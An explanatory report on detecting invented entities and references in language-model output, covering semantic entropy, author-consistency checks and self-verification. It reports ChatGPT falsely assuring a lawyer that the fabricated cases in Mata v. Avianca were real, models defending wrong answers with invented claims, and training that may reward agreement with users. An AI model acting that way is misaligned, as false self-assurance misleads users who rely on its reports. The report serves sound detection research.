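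Entailment judgements can also contradict each other. A classifier may match answer A with B and B with C but not A with C, and the groups then depend on which answer the program compares first. Li and Du treat this as a serious flaw of semantic entropy. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested five very short answers per question and found an average of 0.006 mismatched pairs inside groups for one model and 0.012 for another. At that rate the problem affects about one question in a hundred, so it matters little for names and dates. Longer answers give the classifier more chances to be inconsistent.

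### When some samples are abstentions

An abstention is an answer in which the model says that it does not know or cannot confirm the thing. For a nonexistent entity, an abstention is the right response. The entropy formula has no place for it and counts "I don't know" as one more meaning. This produces misleading scores, as these made-up sets of ten answers about a conference's first year show:

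| Ten answers | Entropy of all ten | Abstentions | Entropy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same year ten times | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Six abstentions, the same year four times | 0.67 | 6 | 0 |
| Six abstentions, four different years | 1.23 | 6 | 1.39 |
| Nine abstentions, one year | 0.33 | 9 | – |
| Ten abstentions | 0 | 10 | – |

Ten abstentions score 0, the same as a well-known fact. A user who saw only the score would conclude that the model knew the date. Six abstentions and four different years score 1.23, which is lower than the 1.42 in the earlier example, even though the model never repeated a year. The abstentions form one large group, which lowers the entropy.

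Removing the abstentions before the calculation and reporting their number separately solves this problem. The four different years then score 1.39, the maximum for four answers, and the four matching years score 0. If only one answer remains, there is nothing to compare it with, so its entropy is always 0 and meaningless, and the number of abstentions is the useful result.

Leaving abstentions in can also raise the score. "I don't know" and "I can find no record of this conference" do not entail each other, so a strict program may put them in different groups. If ten abstentions split into groups of five, three and two, the score would be 1.03, and a model that correctly declined every time would look like one that was making up dates.

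Farquhar and colleagues ran into this problem with GPT-4, which, unlike the open models they tested, often declined to answer. If more than half of the answers contained "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear", they set the score to its maximum. This suited their purpose because they were checking claims that GPT-4 had already made, and a claim that the model will not repeat is suspect. The rule would not suit a test of whether a model invents details about a nonexistent conference, because declining to answer is the best response there and would receive the worst score.

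Phrase lists are also a crude way to find abstentions. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of bias, checked by hand 67 responses that such a filter had flagged and found that 63 were real refusals. In the other four, the phrase appeared in the middle of a long, substantive answer. All 54 responses that began with the phrase were refusals, so a rule limited to the opening words would have produced no false positives but missed nine real refusals. The check covered only flagged responses, so it cannot show how many refusals the filter missed.

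Some answers both abstain and guess. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, calls this partial abstention and gives the example of a model that says it can't answer and then supposes what the answer might be. *SEAT* (2025) used human judges partly because string matching may not separate a genuine "I don't know" from a vague guess. For detecting fabrications, an answer that declines and then offers 2004 should count as 2004, because the user has still received an invented date. A language model can sort answers this way if it is told to return the year given, or "none" if there isn't one.

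### The test on trivia, science and arithmetic

Farquhar and colleagues published their main results in *Nature* in 2024. They used five sets of questions:

- TriviaQA, a collection of trivia
- SQuAD, general-knowledge questions based on Wikipedia passages
- BioASQ, questions about the life sciences
- NQ-Open, questions that people had typed into Google
- SVAMP, arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren

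The experiments used 400 test questions from each of five question sets, without any accompanying passages, because models given the passages made too few errors to study. Six open models answered each question in one short sentence: LLaMA 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. This gave 30 combinations of model and question set.

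For each question, GPT-4 marked the model's low-temperature answer right or wrong against the reference answer, and ten further samples supplied the entropy.

| Method | Mean AUROC over 30 combinations |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), which asks the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.687 |

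Semantic entropy needed no training examples, whereas P(True) had up to 20 solved examples in its prompt. The trained classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different set than the test questions, as they usually do in practice. Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 on all three model families.

An AUROC of 0.79 means that semantic entropy ranks about one in five pairs of correct and incorrect answers in the wrong order. Some of these mistakes are unavoidable, because semantic entropy is low when the model repeats the same error. In an example from Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues, Falcon 40B was asked who created the fictional detective Sergeant Cuff. It answered Charles Dickens instead of Wilkie Collins, with a semantic entropy of 0.

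The models date from 2023, but the result has held up on newer ones. Li and Du measured an average AUROC between 0.79 and 0.81 for semantic entropy on Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and two more recent Mistral models, using a slightly different mix of question sets. A more important limitation for detecting invented entities is that nearly all these questions have an answer. The tests measure how well semantic entropy finds wrong answers about real things, but not how it handles names that refer to nothing.

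### Checking long answers claim by claim

Semantic entropy needs answers that address the same point, and whole paragraphs rarely do. Farquhar and colleagues considered writing each sentence of a biography again and comparing the results, but a new sentence might describe the person's family where the original described a career. The score would then reflect the order of the facts and not whether the model knew them. They used questions to keep the samples on the same point:

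1. A language model splits the text into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim could answer, in two batches of three.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible, with the preceding text as context.
4. A program computes the discrete semantic entropy of the three answers plus the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

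Each question has four answers to compare, so its score ranges from 0 to 1.39. Suppose the claim is that the invented astronomer Tobias Varnholt discovered a comet in 1903. One question asks when he discovered his comet, and the new answers are 1903, 1911 and 1898. With the original 1903, they form groups of two, one and one, for a score of 1.04. Another question asks what he discovered in 1903, and the new answers are a comet, a comet and an asteroid. With the original comet, they form groups of three and one, for a score of 0.56. The two scores average 0.80. The second is lower partly because the question supplies the year, which leaves the model less to invent.

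Farquhar and colleagues told the model that writes the questions not to use specific facts from the claim, but they still identify question writing as the main source of errors. They ran the prompt twice because the questions sometimes missed obvious aspects of a claim. The method also needs many model calls. Each claim takes two calls to write the questions and eighteen to answer them, so 150 claims take 3,000 calls before any entailment checks.

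For these short answers they used the small classifier with a looser rule. Two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule would have put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in the same group. But it also makes the order of the answers matter more. If "1998" comes first, "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998" both join its group, although they contradict each other. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "3 March 1998" starts its own group.

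The researchers tested the method on GPT-4 biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. They checked the biographies' 150 claims by hand and found that 45 were wrong. Semantic entropy was better at ranking the wrong claims than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, and better than a version of P(True) adapted to long text. P(True) did slightly better once the methods had discarded the most suspicious 20% of claims. With only 45 errors from 21 biographies, chance could have substantially affected the results, and the test included only real people.

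Some versions save many model calls by skipping the questions. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) draws 25 new answers to the original prompt and has a classifier label each one as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. It then computes the entropy over these three groups. The entropy doesn't show which group the answers fall into, so it is 0 whether all 25 support the claim, contradict it or do neither. Of the five samples about Varnholt in the SelfCheckGPT example, one contradicted the 1903 comet and four did not mention comets, which gives an entropy of 0.50. If no sample had mentioned a comet, the entropy would have been 0, whereas SelfCheckGPT with prompting gives the claim its highest suspicion score in both cases. Checking which group is largest, as well as the entropy, helps avoid this problem.

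*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses another version of semantic entropy as a baseline, in which the model continues the text several times from the same point. Farquhar and colleagues wrote questions instead because these continuations can drift to different subjects.

### What later variants add

In the *Nature* experiments, replacing naive entropy with semantic entropy raised the average AUROC by ten points out of 100. Later refinements have mostly added one to three more points.

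Several variants replace the yes-or-no decision about whether two answers share a meaning with a degree of similarity. Kernel language entropy, a method from 2024, puts the similarities between all pairs of answers into a table and computes an entropy from the table's eigenvalues instead of the group shares. Two identical answers give eigenvalues of 1 and 0 and an entropy of 0. Two unrelated answers give 0.5 and 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69. If the answers are half similar, as a classifier might rate "2003" and "September 2003", the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25 and the entropy is 0.56, so a disagreement over precision adds less to the score than a disagreement over the year.

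Li and Du's own method combines two measures of similarity and lets each answer belong partly to several groups. It also uses a form of entropy with an adjustable setting that gives more weight to the largest groups. They compared it with the other methods on four question sets, using the same ten samples for each. The figures are average AUROCs multiplied by 100.

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Mistral Nemo 12B |
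|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 79.0 | 79.6 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 79.4 | 80.3 | 79.3 | 79.6 |
| Semantic entropy | 80.1 | 80.7 | 79.3 | 80.0 |
| Kernel language entropy | 79.3 | 81.6 | 80.7 | 81.6 |
| Average similarity between answers | 80.5 | 82.4 | 81.4 | 81.5 |
| Li and Du's method | 80.9 | 82.8 | 81.9 | 82.1 |

Li and Du's method beat semantic entropy by 0.8 to 2.6 points. Simply averaging the similarity between answers achieved most of that gain, coming within 0.7 points of their method on every model. They chose the value of their method's adjustable setting after trying six values on the same question sets with Llama 3.2 1B. With the value that corresponds to ordinary entropy, their method scored 79.6 on that model, slightly below semantic entropy.

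Similarity helps most when answers are longer. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, found that the number of groups rises with answer length, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD. If every answer forms its own group, the discrete score is the same for every question and is useless for detection. Their variant drops the groups and measures how close each answer is to the others, giving the nearest ones the most weight. It reduces to discrete semantic entropy if every pair of answers is either fully alike or not alike at all. Nguyen and colleagues report clear improvements over semantic entropy on question answering, summarisation and translation, but tested only single-sentence outputs. The variant also needs suitable settings, and it did worse at temperatures of 0.5 and 2.0 than at 1.0.

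Evidential semantic entropy, the method of Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues, accounts for answers that the model could have given but did not. In the Walton example, the five samples had a combined probability of 0.8. If every probability were halved, the combined probability would be 0.4 and the model would be far less certain, but semantic entropy would still be 1.07 because it rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The evidential version spreads the missing probability over all the possible meanings, including one for unseen answers, and gives 1.27 in the first case and 1.52 in the second. It also treats "queen elizabeth ii" as a more precise form of "queen elizabeth" instead of a competing answer.

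Across 40 combinations of model and question set, the evidential version beat semantic entropy significantly more often than expected by chance. For three of the ten models, the differences ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 2.8. Each score has a margin of error of about two to three points, so the gain on any one question set could easily be luck. The consistency across many sets is better evidence. The method requires word probabilities and very short answers, so it can't be used with many commercial chat services.

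The method in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) also needs word probabilities. It estimates how sensitive each answer's probability is to small changes and adjusts unstable probabilities before computing the entropy. The paper reports consistent gains across 116 experiments, all on models with 13 billion parameters or fewer.

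A user who has only the text of the answers can do nearly as well as semantic entropy by counting the groups of answers that share a meaning. In Li and Du's comparison, this count scored at most 1.1 points below semantic entropy. McCabe and colleagues found that their corrected count, which estimated about seven possible years for the invented conference, flagged wrong answers as well as or better than many more elaborate methods.

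## Checking a suspect reference by asking for its authors

Samples are easiest to compare when a question has one short, fixed answer, as "Who wrote it?" does for a book or paper. Agrawal and colleagues used this question to find invented references without consulting a library catalogue. The user takes a title that a model has supplied, asks the same model in several fresh sessions who wrote it, and distrusts the title if the names change.

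They compare invented references to the fruit fly, a convenient subject for biologists, because models invent references often and a web search can usually show whether a title exists.

### Why an open question tests more than a yes

A direct query asks the model whether something exists, for example "Is there a paper entitled 'Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey'?" An indirect query asks for a detail, such as that paper's authors, and is repeated so that the answers can be compared. In Agrawal and colleagues' illustration, the model answers yes to the direct query but gives different authors in different sessions.

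Asking whether a paper exists gives almost nothing to compare between sessions. Two sessions can both say yes even if one would credit the paper to Anup Rao and the other to Ran Gelles. Models also lean towards yes when a title sounds plausible, such as that of a survey on a well-known subject. If a title gets a yes 80% of the time, three sessions all say yes about half the time. Asking for the author list leaves far more room for disagreement, because sessions only agree if they pick the same few people out of thousands of researchers.

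The indirect query is also worded as if the paper exists. This is useful here because it prompts the model to produce names that the user can compare, though it would be a poor way to find out who wrote something.

Agrawal and colleagues took the idea from advice that detectives should interview witnesses separately and ask them open questions. Asking each witness what the suspect was holding reveals more than asking whether it was a gun in the right hand, since people who saw nothing can all say yes. But unlike separate witnesses, three sessions with one model draw on the same probabilities. If the title suggests a name, all three sessions will tend to give it, much as witnesses who had read the same newspaper report might give the same account.

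### How the test worked

1. Agrawal and colleagues took a list of 543 computer science topics from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and drew 200 at random.
2. They asked each of six models for five existing references on every topic, titles only, which gave 1,000 titles per model.
3. They searched for each title in quotation marks with Bing and labelled it invented if nothing came up.
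4. Each model answered three direct queries about each of its own titles, ten times each at temperature 1. The score was the share of answers containing "yes".
5. In three separate sessions, also at temperature 1, the same model named the authors of each title.
6. The model then compared the author lists in pairs and rated each overlap from 0 to 100%. The average was the title's score.

A high score here suggests that the reference is real, whereas a high SelfCheckGPT score suggests invention. The three direct queries differed in how much context they gave. One asked only whether the reference existed, another added that a language model had generated it, and another also showed other references for comparison.

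Four computer scientists checked the Bing search labels by classifying 100 of GPT-4's titles themselves. One matched the labels on all 100 titles, and the other three each matched on 99.

Agrawal and colleagues first compared the names by ordinary text matching, but this was inaccurate, so they had the model compare them instead and told it to ignore small differences such as middle initials and accents. An answer that is not a list of authors counts as zero overlap, so a title gets the lowest score when the model declines to name anyone. This is appropriate for nonexistent papers and avoids the problem that refusals cause for semantic entropy.

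### One title worked through

For "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", Agrawal and colleagues print three different author lists:

- Mark Braverman, Ankit Garg, Denis Pankratov and Omri Weinstein
- Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai
- Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff

No name appears twice, so all three pairwise overlaps are 0% and the title scores 0. The names are not random, though, since one of the answers comes from a similar title, the real textbook *Communication Complexity and Applications* by Rao and Yehudayoff.

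Suppose the last answer had been Ran Gelles and Amit Sahai instead. It would share two names with the second list, out of three distinct names across both lists, which is an overlap of 67%. The other two pairs would still have no overlap, so the title would score 0.22. The prompt does not define how to calculate overlap, so a model could reasonably give a different percentage for the same two lists.

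### Results on the models of 2023

| Model | Invented titles | Best single method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.8% | Plain direct query, narrowly |
| ChatGPT | 59.6% | Indirect query |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.2% | Indirect query |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.3% | Direct query with context |
| GPT-3 | 73.6% | Indirect query |
| Llama 2 13B | 76.7% | Direct query with context |

On GPT-4, the indirect query had an AUROC of 0.878 and the direct query 0.887, a difference too small to favour either. On ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, the indirect query clearly did better. It also left fewer invented titles when the same number of titles were kept.

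Averaging the indirect score with the combined direct score gave the best AUROC on every model. The two kinds of query probably fail on different titles. A model can accept a plausible invented survey when asked about it directly, but give three different sets of authors when asked who wrote it.

Neither kind of query worked well on GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama models, and Llama 2 7B did worst. The indirect query depends on the model having learned who wrote real papers. A model that has learned few authors gives inconsistent names for real and invented titles alike.

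Agrawal and colleagues also list 30 randomly chosen titles of each kind for GPT-4 and ChatGPT, with their indirect scores. If a user kept every title that scored at least 0.5, the outcome would be:

| Model | Real titles kept | Invented titles kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| ChatGPT | 17 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

A score of exactly 0 was a better sign of invention on GPT-4 than on ChatGPT. On GPT-4, 26 of the 30 invented titles and 2 of the 30 real ones scored 0, compared with 23 and 8 on ChatGPT. The labels are also slightly inaccurate. Bing found nothing for "Intellectual Property Law and Policy in the Digital Economy", but a manual search found a match with the same title.

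The study cost about $412 at May 2023 prices, including $75 for the searches. Checking GPT-4's 1,000 titles by every method cost about $74, or 7 cents a title. Agrawal and colleagues call their methods "only partially reliable and impractically expensive" and accept that a publication index would catch more invented references. They present the experiment mainly as evidence about models. They argue that if a model can often separate its invented titles from real ones, part of the problem lies in how it generates text, and developers could reduce fabrication without retraining. The results support this argument for the larger models but give it little support for the smaller ones.

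### When an invented title draws a real book's authors

GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making". When asked who wrote it, GPT-4 named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman in all three sessions. They wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The overlap between every pair of answers was 100%, so the invented title looked as reliable as a famous textbook. For another invented title, "Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization", two of three sessions named John Tukey, who wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*. If the third session named somebody else, the overlaps were 100%, 0% and 0%, and the title scored 0.33.

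When an invented title starts with the exact words of a well-known one, the model is very likely to name the real title's authors, even though it has learned nothing about the longer title. Two other invented titles that scored 1 also closely resembled real ones. ChatGPT added "Technological Challenges and Solutions" to *Design and Implementation of Digital Libraries*, and GPT-4 reworked *Enterprise Modeling with 4EM*.

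How often this matters depends on how many invented references are distorted copies of real works, and estimates differ widely. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) compared references from ten models with three scholarly databases. Of those that failed to match, 58% were close enough that they were probably real, 31% resembled a real work but had errors, and only 6% resembled no real work. By contrast, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites Ansari's analysis of 100 fabricated citations in papers from the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2025. Ansari classed 66% as wholly invented and 27% as partly corrupted.

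The two counts measure different things. Naser's program scored each reference by its similarity to the closest database entry, with title words counting for 60% and authors and year for 20% each. A large database usually contains some title with several of the same words, so the program may classify a reference as a distorted copy when a person would call it invented. Ansari coded the citations by hand, but only those that had appeared in published papers.

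The check can catch an invented title that combines real ones. GPT-4's "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing" could be a blend of several real titles, and it scored 0. The check seems most likely to miss an invented title when most of its wording comes from a single famous work.

A user can guard against this by asking the question in reverse. If three sessions agree on Hillier and Lieberman, the user can ask a new session which books they wrote together. If the answer lists *Introduction to Operations Research* but not the longer title, the three sessions probably agreed because of the shorter one. Agrawal and colleagues did not test this check. The answer would be hard to interpret for authors with many publications, because a missing title would be weak evidence that the reference is invented.

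Stock names could also make a model repeat itself. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, asked models to write biographies of fictional experts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash called the expert Aris Thorne in 93% of 30 responses. If a model used such a name for an unfamiliar paper, three sessions could produce the same invented author. Because the prompts asked for fiction, the results do not show how often this happens when a model is asked who wrote a given title. Stock names do appear on fabricated papers, however. Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records on Zenodo, an open research archive, that were listed as coming from two nonexistent journals, and 77 of them named Elena Vasquez, a stock name from Anthropic's Claude models.

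### When a real paper looks invented

A model may have learned a paper's title but not its authors. When asked for references, ChatGPT produced the real titles *Handbook of Imaging Materials* and *Advanced Logic Synthesis*, and both scored 0 on the author check. GPT-4 produced the real title "Deep Learning for Computer Vision: A Brief Review", which scored only 0.08.

Some works also have no obvious author. ChatGPT's list included the proceedings of a 2003 conference on trust management, which scored 0.25, and a web accessibility standard, which scored 0.61. One session might name the editors of such a work and another a contributor or the organisation that issued it, so the answers would differ because the question is unclear. Asking "Who wrote or edited it?" may help with proceedings, but standards are easier to check by their number.

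With newer models, the author check probably raises more false alarms on obscure papers than on well-known ones. Naser found that the real papers his models cited had median citation counts from 359 to over 1,000, whereas typical papers in the four fields he tested had 50 to 100. In language processing and AI, 27% of references were unmatched, compared with 50% in structural engineering, which publishes more in subscription journals. An engineer will therefore probably see the model's answers change for more real papers than an AI researcher will.

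Agrawal and colleagues consider false alarms less harmful than missing invented references, because a user who discards a real paper loses one source, while a user who keeps an invented one may publish it. This holds for someone building a reading list, but not for a teacher or journal editor who suspects somebody of making up references. For them, a low score only justifies looking up the paper.

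### Evidence from newer models

Models released since 2023 still invent references. In Naser's test, the share of unmatched references ranged from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. His test did not include the largest models. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, most of them from 2025, on 40 areas of computer science. DeepSeek-V3.1 invented 14% of its references, GPT-5 invented 51%, and Tencent's small Hunyuan model invented 95%. These rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the prompt required an exact number of references and forbade apologies, so a model could not follow it and return a shorter list.

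Both studies repeated the request for references, which is similar to the author check. In Naser's results, 88.9% of references that appeared in at least two of three runs matched a real work, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared in only one. This gap probably overstates how well repetition works for references recalled from memory, because his totals include answers to prompts that supplied a list of real papers to choose from. A paper picked from such a list is certain to exist and likely to be picked again.

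Xu and colleagues define stability as 1 minus the ratio of different titles to total titles across runs. GPT-5 scored 0.51 on its real references and 0.04 on its invented ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.57 and 0.18. All 13 models scored higher on real references than on invented ones. Even four identical lists of 30 titles would score only 0.75 (30 different titles out of 120), so 0.57 represents a lot of repetition.

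Repeating the request takes little effort, but it cannot confirm that a paper is real if the model mentions it only once. More than a quarter of Naser's one-off references were real. It makes sense to repeat the request first and then ask who wrote each paper whose title did not recur.

Direct queries did badly on newer models. Xu and colleagues gave each model 100 complete references from their survey of published papers, 50 valid and 50 invalid, and asked whether each was real and accurate. Even with web search and step-by-step reasoning, the models averaged 38% accuracy, and GPT-5 got 36%. Baidu's ERNIE did best with 56%, but only by rejecting almost everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references. Random guessing would average 50%, so the low scores may partly reflect unusable answers counted as errors. The test was also harder than Agrawal and colleagues' because it treated a reference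 with the right title and a wrong year as invalid. The result does not show that asking for authors would have worked better on the same references, but it gives no reason to trust a model that says yes once to a direct query.

The spread of invented references has also made web search less reliable for checking whether a reference is real. Xu and colleagues found at least one invalid citation in 604 of 56,381 papers from leading AI and security conferences. Sixteen of them cited a real paper, AugMix, under the same incorrect title. A search for that title in quotation marks would now return results, so Agrawal and colleagues' rule would label it real. The publisher's listing or the conference's table of contents is safer to check.

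### Asking for the year, venue or findings

Agrawal and colleagues suggest also asking about a paper's year or venue (the journal or conference that published it). They warn that the same paper may appear as a preprint, at a workshop, at a conference and in a journal over several years. A model could then give a different correct year in each of two sessions, and the check would count this as a disagreement.

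Sessions also agree too easily on the year of an invented paper. If a model picks at random among five recent years, any two sessions agree one time in five, so an invented paper would score 0.2 on average, while author lists would usually score close to 0. Venues have the same weakness as years, since most fields have only a few famous conferences, and a model may well assign an invented machine learning paper to NeurIPS every time.

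The year is still useful as a warning sign. Xu and colleagues found that 28% of the references their models dated to 2000 were invented, compared with 99% of those dated to 2025. The models' training data included few or no papers from 2025, so a recent date mainly shows that the model is unlikely to have learned the paper. The year alone was a weak detector in Naser's data, with an AUROC of 0.62. A classifier that combined it with 26 other features, such as the number of authors and the length of the title, reached 0.876, and averaged 0.834 on models it had not been trained on. The classifier requires no further questions to the model, but it detects only whether a reference looks like a typical invention. For example, "et al." appeared in 22% of matched references and only 5% of unmatched ones, but a change in formatting would remove this difference.

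Extra details are most useful for catching a real paper with false details attached. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that all 100 of Ansari's fabricated citations had several wrong fields. Agrawal and colleagues' author check uses only the title, so it would pass a real title with the wrong names beside it. To catch this error, the user can compare the names from the fresh sessions with those in the reference. If the names match across sessions but differ from the reference, the title probably belongs to a real paper and the printed authors are probably wrong.

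For things other than references, Agrawal and colleagues propose asking for "notable, distinguishing details" and having a model judge whether the answers agree, but they did not test this. For a paper, that could mean asking what it found. However, a model can use the topic in the title to produce similar, plausible findings for a study that never took place. It is less able to infer details the title does not suggest, such as the number of participants or the name of a dataset. Asking for those details is also more likely to make a real paper look invented, because a model may have learned who wrote a study but not how many people took part.

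## Asking the model whether its own answer is true

Most people who doubt a model's answer ask it whether the answer is true, rather than comparing samples or asking for authors. This is called self-verification. It takes one more question, but the model has the same gaps in its knowledge when it judges the answer as when it gave it.

### Forms of the check

If a model says that the invented conference Methods in Intelligent Human began in 2004, a user can question that answer in several ways.

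- **In the same conversation.** The user types "Is that a real conference?" The model then computes its reply from everything said so far, including its own claim about 2004.
- **In a fresh session.** The user asks "Does a conference called Methods in Intelligent Human exist?" and the model has only that sentence to work from.
- **As a probability.** The user shows the model the question and the proposed answer, asks it to choose between True and False, and reads the probability of each choice. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, call the result P(True).
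- **As a stated confidence.** The user asks for a percentage. This works on any chat service, but the model generates the number as it generates any other text, and the section on testing detectors examines how it behaves on invented entities.

P(True) is the probability the model gives True divided by the combined probability it gives True and False. If the model gives True 0.45 and False 0.15, with the rest on other words, P(True) is 0.45 divided by 0.60, or 0.75. If a service doesn't provide these probabilities, the user can ask the question ten times and count the yes answers, as Agrawal and colleagues did in their direct queries about references.

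### What ChatGPT replied in Mata v. Avianca

A self-check failed to stop two New York lawyers from citing made-up cases, for which a judge sanctioned them. Their client, Roberto Mata, had sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for decisions holding that a bankruptcy pauses the time limit. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) quotes his prompts, including "show me more cases" and a request for case law "in support" of the argument. Both were worded as if such cases existed.

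ChatGPT supplied six decisions that the lawyers later admitted do not exist:

- *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*
- *Shaboon v. Egyptair*
- *Petersen v. Iran Air*
- *Martinez v. Delta Airlines*
- *Estate of Durden v. KLM Royal Dutch Airlines*
- *Miller v. United Airlines*

*Varghese* looked authentic at a glance. It named a federal appeals court, a docket number and three real judges, but one of the judges sat on a different court, and the docket number and page reference belonged to other cases. The text starts as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes a complaint by Anish Varghese that an airline kept him off an overbooked flight. Castel calls the legal analysis "gibberish".

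Schwartz asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and "Are the other cases you provided fake". It replied that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" and that the other cases were real and could be found in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. The words "you provided" suggest that he asked in the same conversation that had produced the cases.

It is unclear how far these replies misled him. His first sworn statement implied that he had asked before submitting the cases and had relied on the answer. In a later one, he said he had asked after Judge Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the cases were fake. Castel treated the conflict as evidence of bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty. Schwartz also testified that he had searched for *Varghese* himself and found nothing, which was better evidence than anything ChatGPT told him.

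### The earlier answer stays in the conversation

Once a model has invented a detail in a conversation, its later answers are more likely to agree with that detail. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied this effect within single answers in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions for ChatGPT and GPT-4. A third asked whether a number was prime, a third whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and a third whether a list of flights connected two cities.

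ChatGPT and GPT-4 both opened with yes or no more than 95% of the time, before any working. ChatGPT averaged 39.9% correct and GPT-4 only 16.6%. They then justified their wrong answers with false claims. For example, GPT-4 answered that 10,733 was not prime because it equals 3 × 3,577, but that product is 10,731. Asked in a new session whether 10,733 is divisible by 3, GPT-4 answered no. Overall, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims in a new session and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

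The result favours a fresh session, but it carries over only partly to invented entities. GPT-4 could reject the factor of 3 because it can do the division, and it could reject an invented flight because the prompt listed the real ones. It has no comparable way to reject a conference that no document mentions. The new questions were also narrower than the original ones, so some of the improvement may come from the simpler questions rather than the new session. Zhang and colleagues also tested only false claims, so a model that tends to answer no would have scored well too.

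Asking the model again in the same conversation may make things worse. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to associations between pieces of text. It notes that a false premise or a repeated wrong answer in the context strengthens the association with the invented detail. If that is right, each "yes, it exists" makes the next one more likely.

### The question assumes that the thing exists

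Models fabricate more when a question assumes the entity exists. The best evidence comes from Jung and Gonen, whose benchmark contains 62,411 invented names. About 25,500 are names of entities such as festivals, elections and battles, which they made in the same way as Methods in Intelligent Human. The other 36,901 are technical terms, which they made by replacing words in real terms, sometimes with blends of other words. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry" (from "enteric" and "macromolecule").

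They asked four questions about each name: whether it existed, what it meant, when it originated or took place, and where. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each reply declined to answer, counting a denial that the thing exists as declining. On 120 replies, its judgements agreed with those of four people about as well as the people agreed with one another.

Six widely used open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, answered every question in the benchmark. They treated an invented name as real on 16.2% of the existence questions and 33.4% of the questions about meaning. Jung and Gonen tested 21 models, most of them on only part of the benchmark. The table gives the percentage of wrong replies about invented entities for some of these models.

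| Model | Does it exist? | What does it refer to? | Where was it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 7.9 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 86.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 3.9 | 57.7 | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 15.2 | 66.8 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.3 | 33.7 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3 | 28.6 | 36.2 |

GPT-OSS almost always denied that an invented event existed, yet when asked where these events had happened, it gave a location for two in three. For entities, Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better on questions about existence than on questions about meaning, but for invented technical terms its error rate was 2.8% on existence and 35.0% on meaning. The value of an existence question therefore depends on the model and on the kind of name.

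An existence question probably catches fewer than 84% of fabrications, because a user normally asks it about a name for which the model has already invented something, and those are probably the most familiar-looking names. If confirming a fake name were unrelated to inventing a meaning for it, the model would confirm about 16% of the names it had invented meanings for. If the model had invented a meaning for every name it confirmed, the share would be 16.2 divided by 33.4, or about 49%. The true figure probably lies between the two. The upper limit, calculated the same way, is 7% for GPT-OSS on entities and 55% for Gemma 3 12B.

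Suppose a user checks 100 names, half of them invented, and the model confirms 90% of the real ones (an assumed rate) and 49% of the invented ones (the pessimistic figure). It then confirms 45 real names and about 25 invented ones, so more than a third of its confirmations are wrong. It rejects about 25 invented names and 5 real ones, so about a sixth of its rejections are wrong.

Cautious models are more likely to answer no wrongly. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which declined most often on invented names, also declined relatively often on real ones. A correct no can also come with new fabrications. Among 64 replies that declined to answer, Jung and Gonen found 23 that made specific claims about related things, and 11 of those 23 contained something false or nonexistent. If a model denies that a conference exists and suggests another one that the user may have meant, the suggestion needs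 checking too.

### Training may reward agreement

Developers train chat assistants partly on people's ratings of their replies. If raters prefer replies that are confident and agree with them, the training will favour keeping or changing an answer depending on how the user sounds. The reply to "Are you sure?" would then depend more on the user's tone than on the facts.

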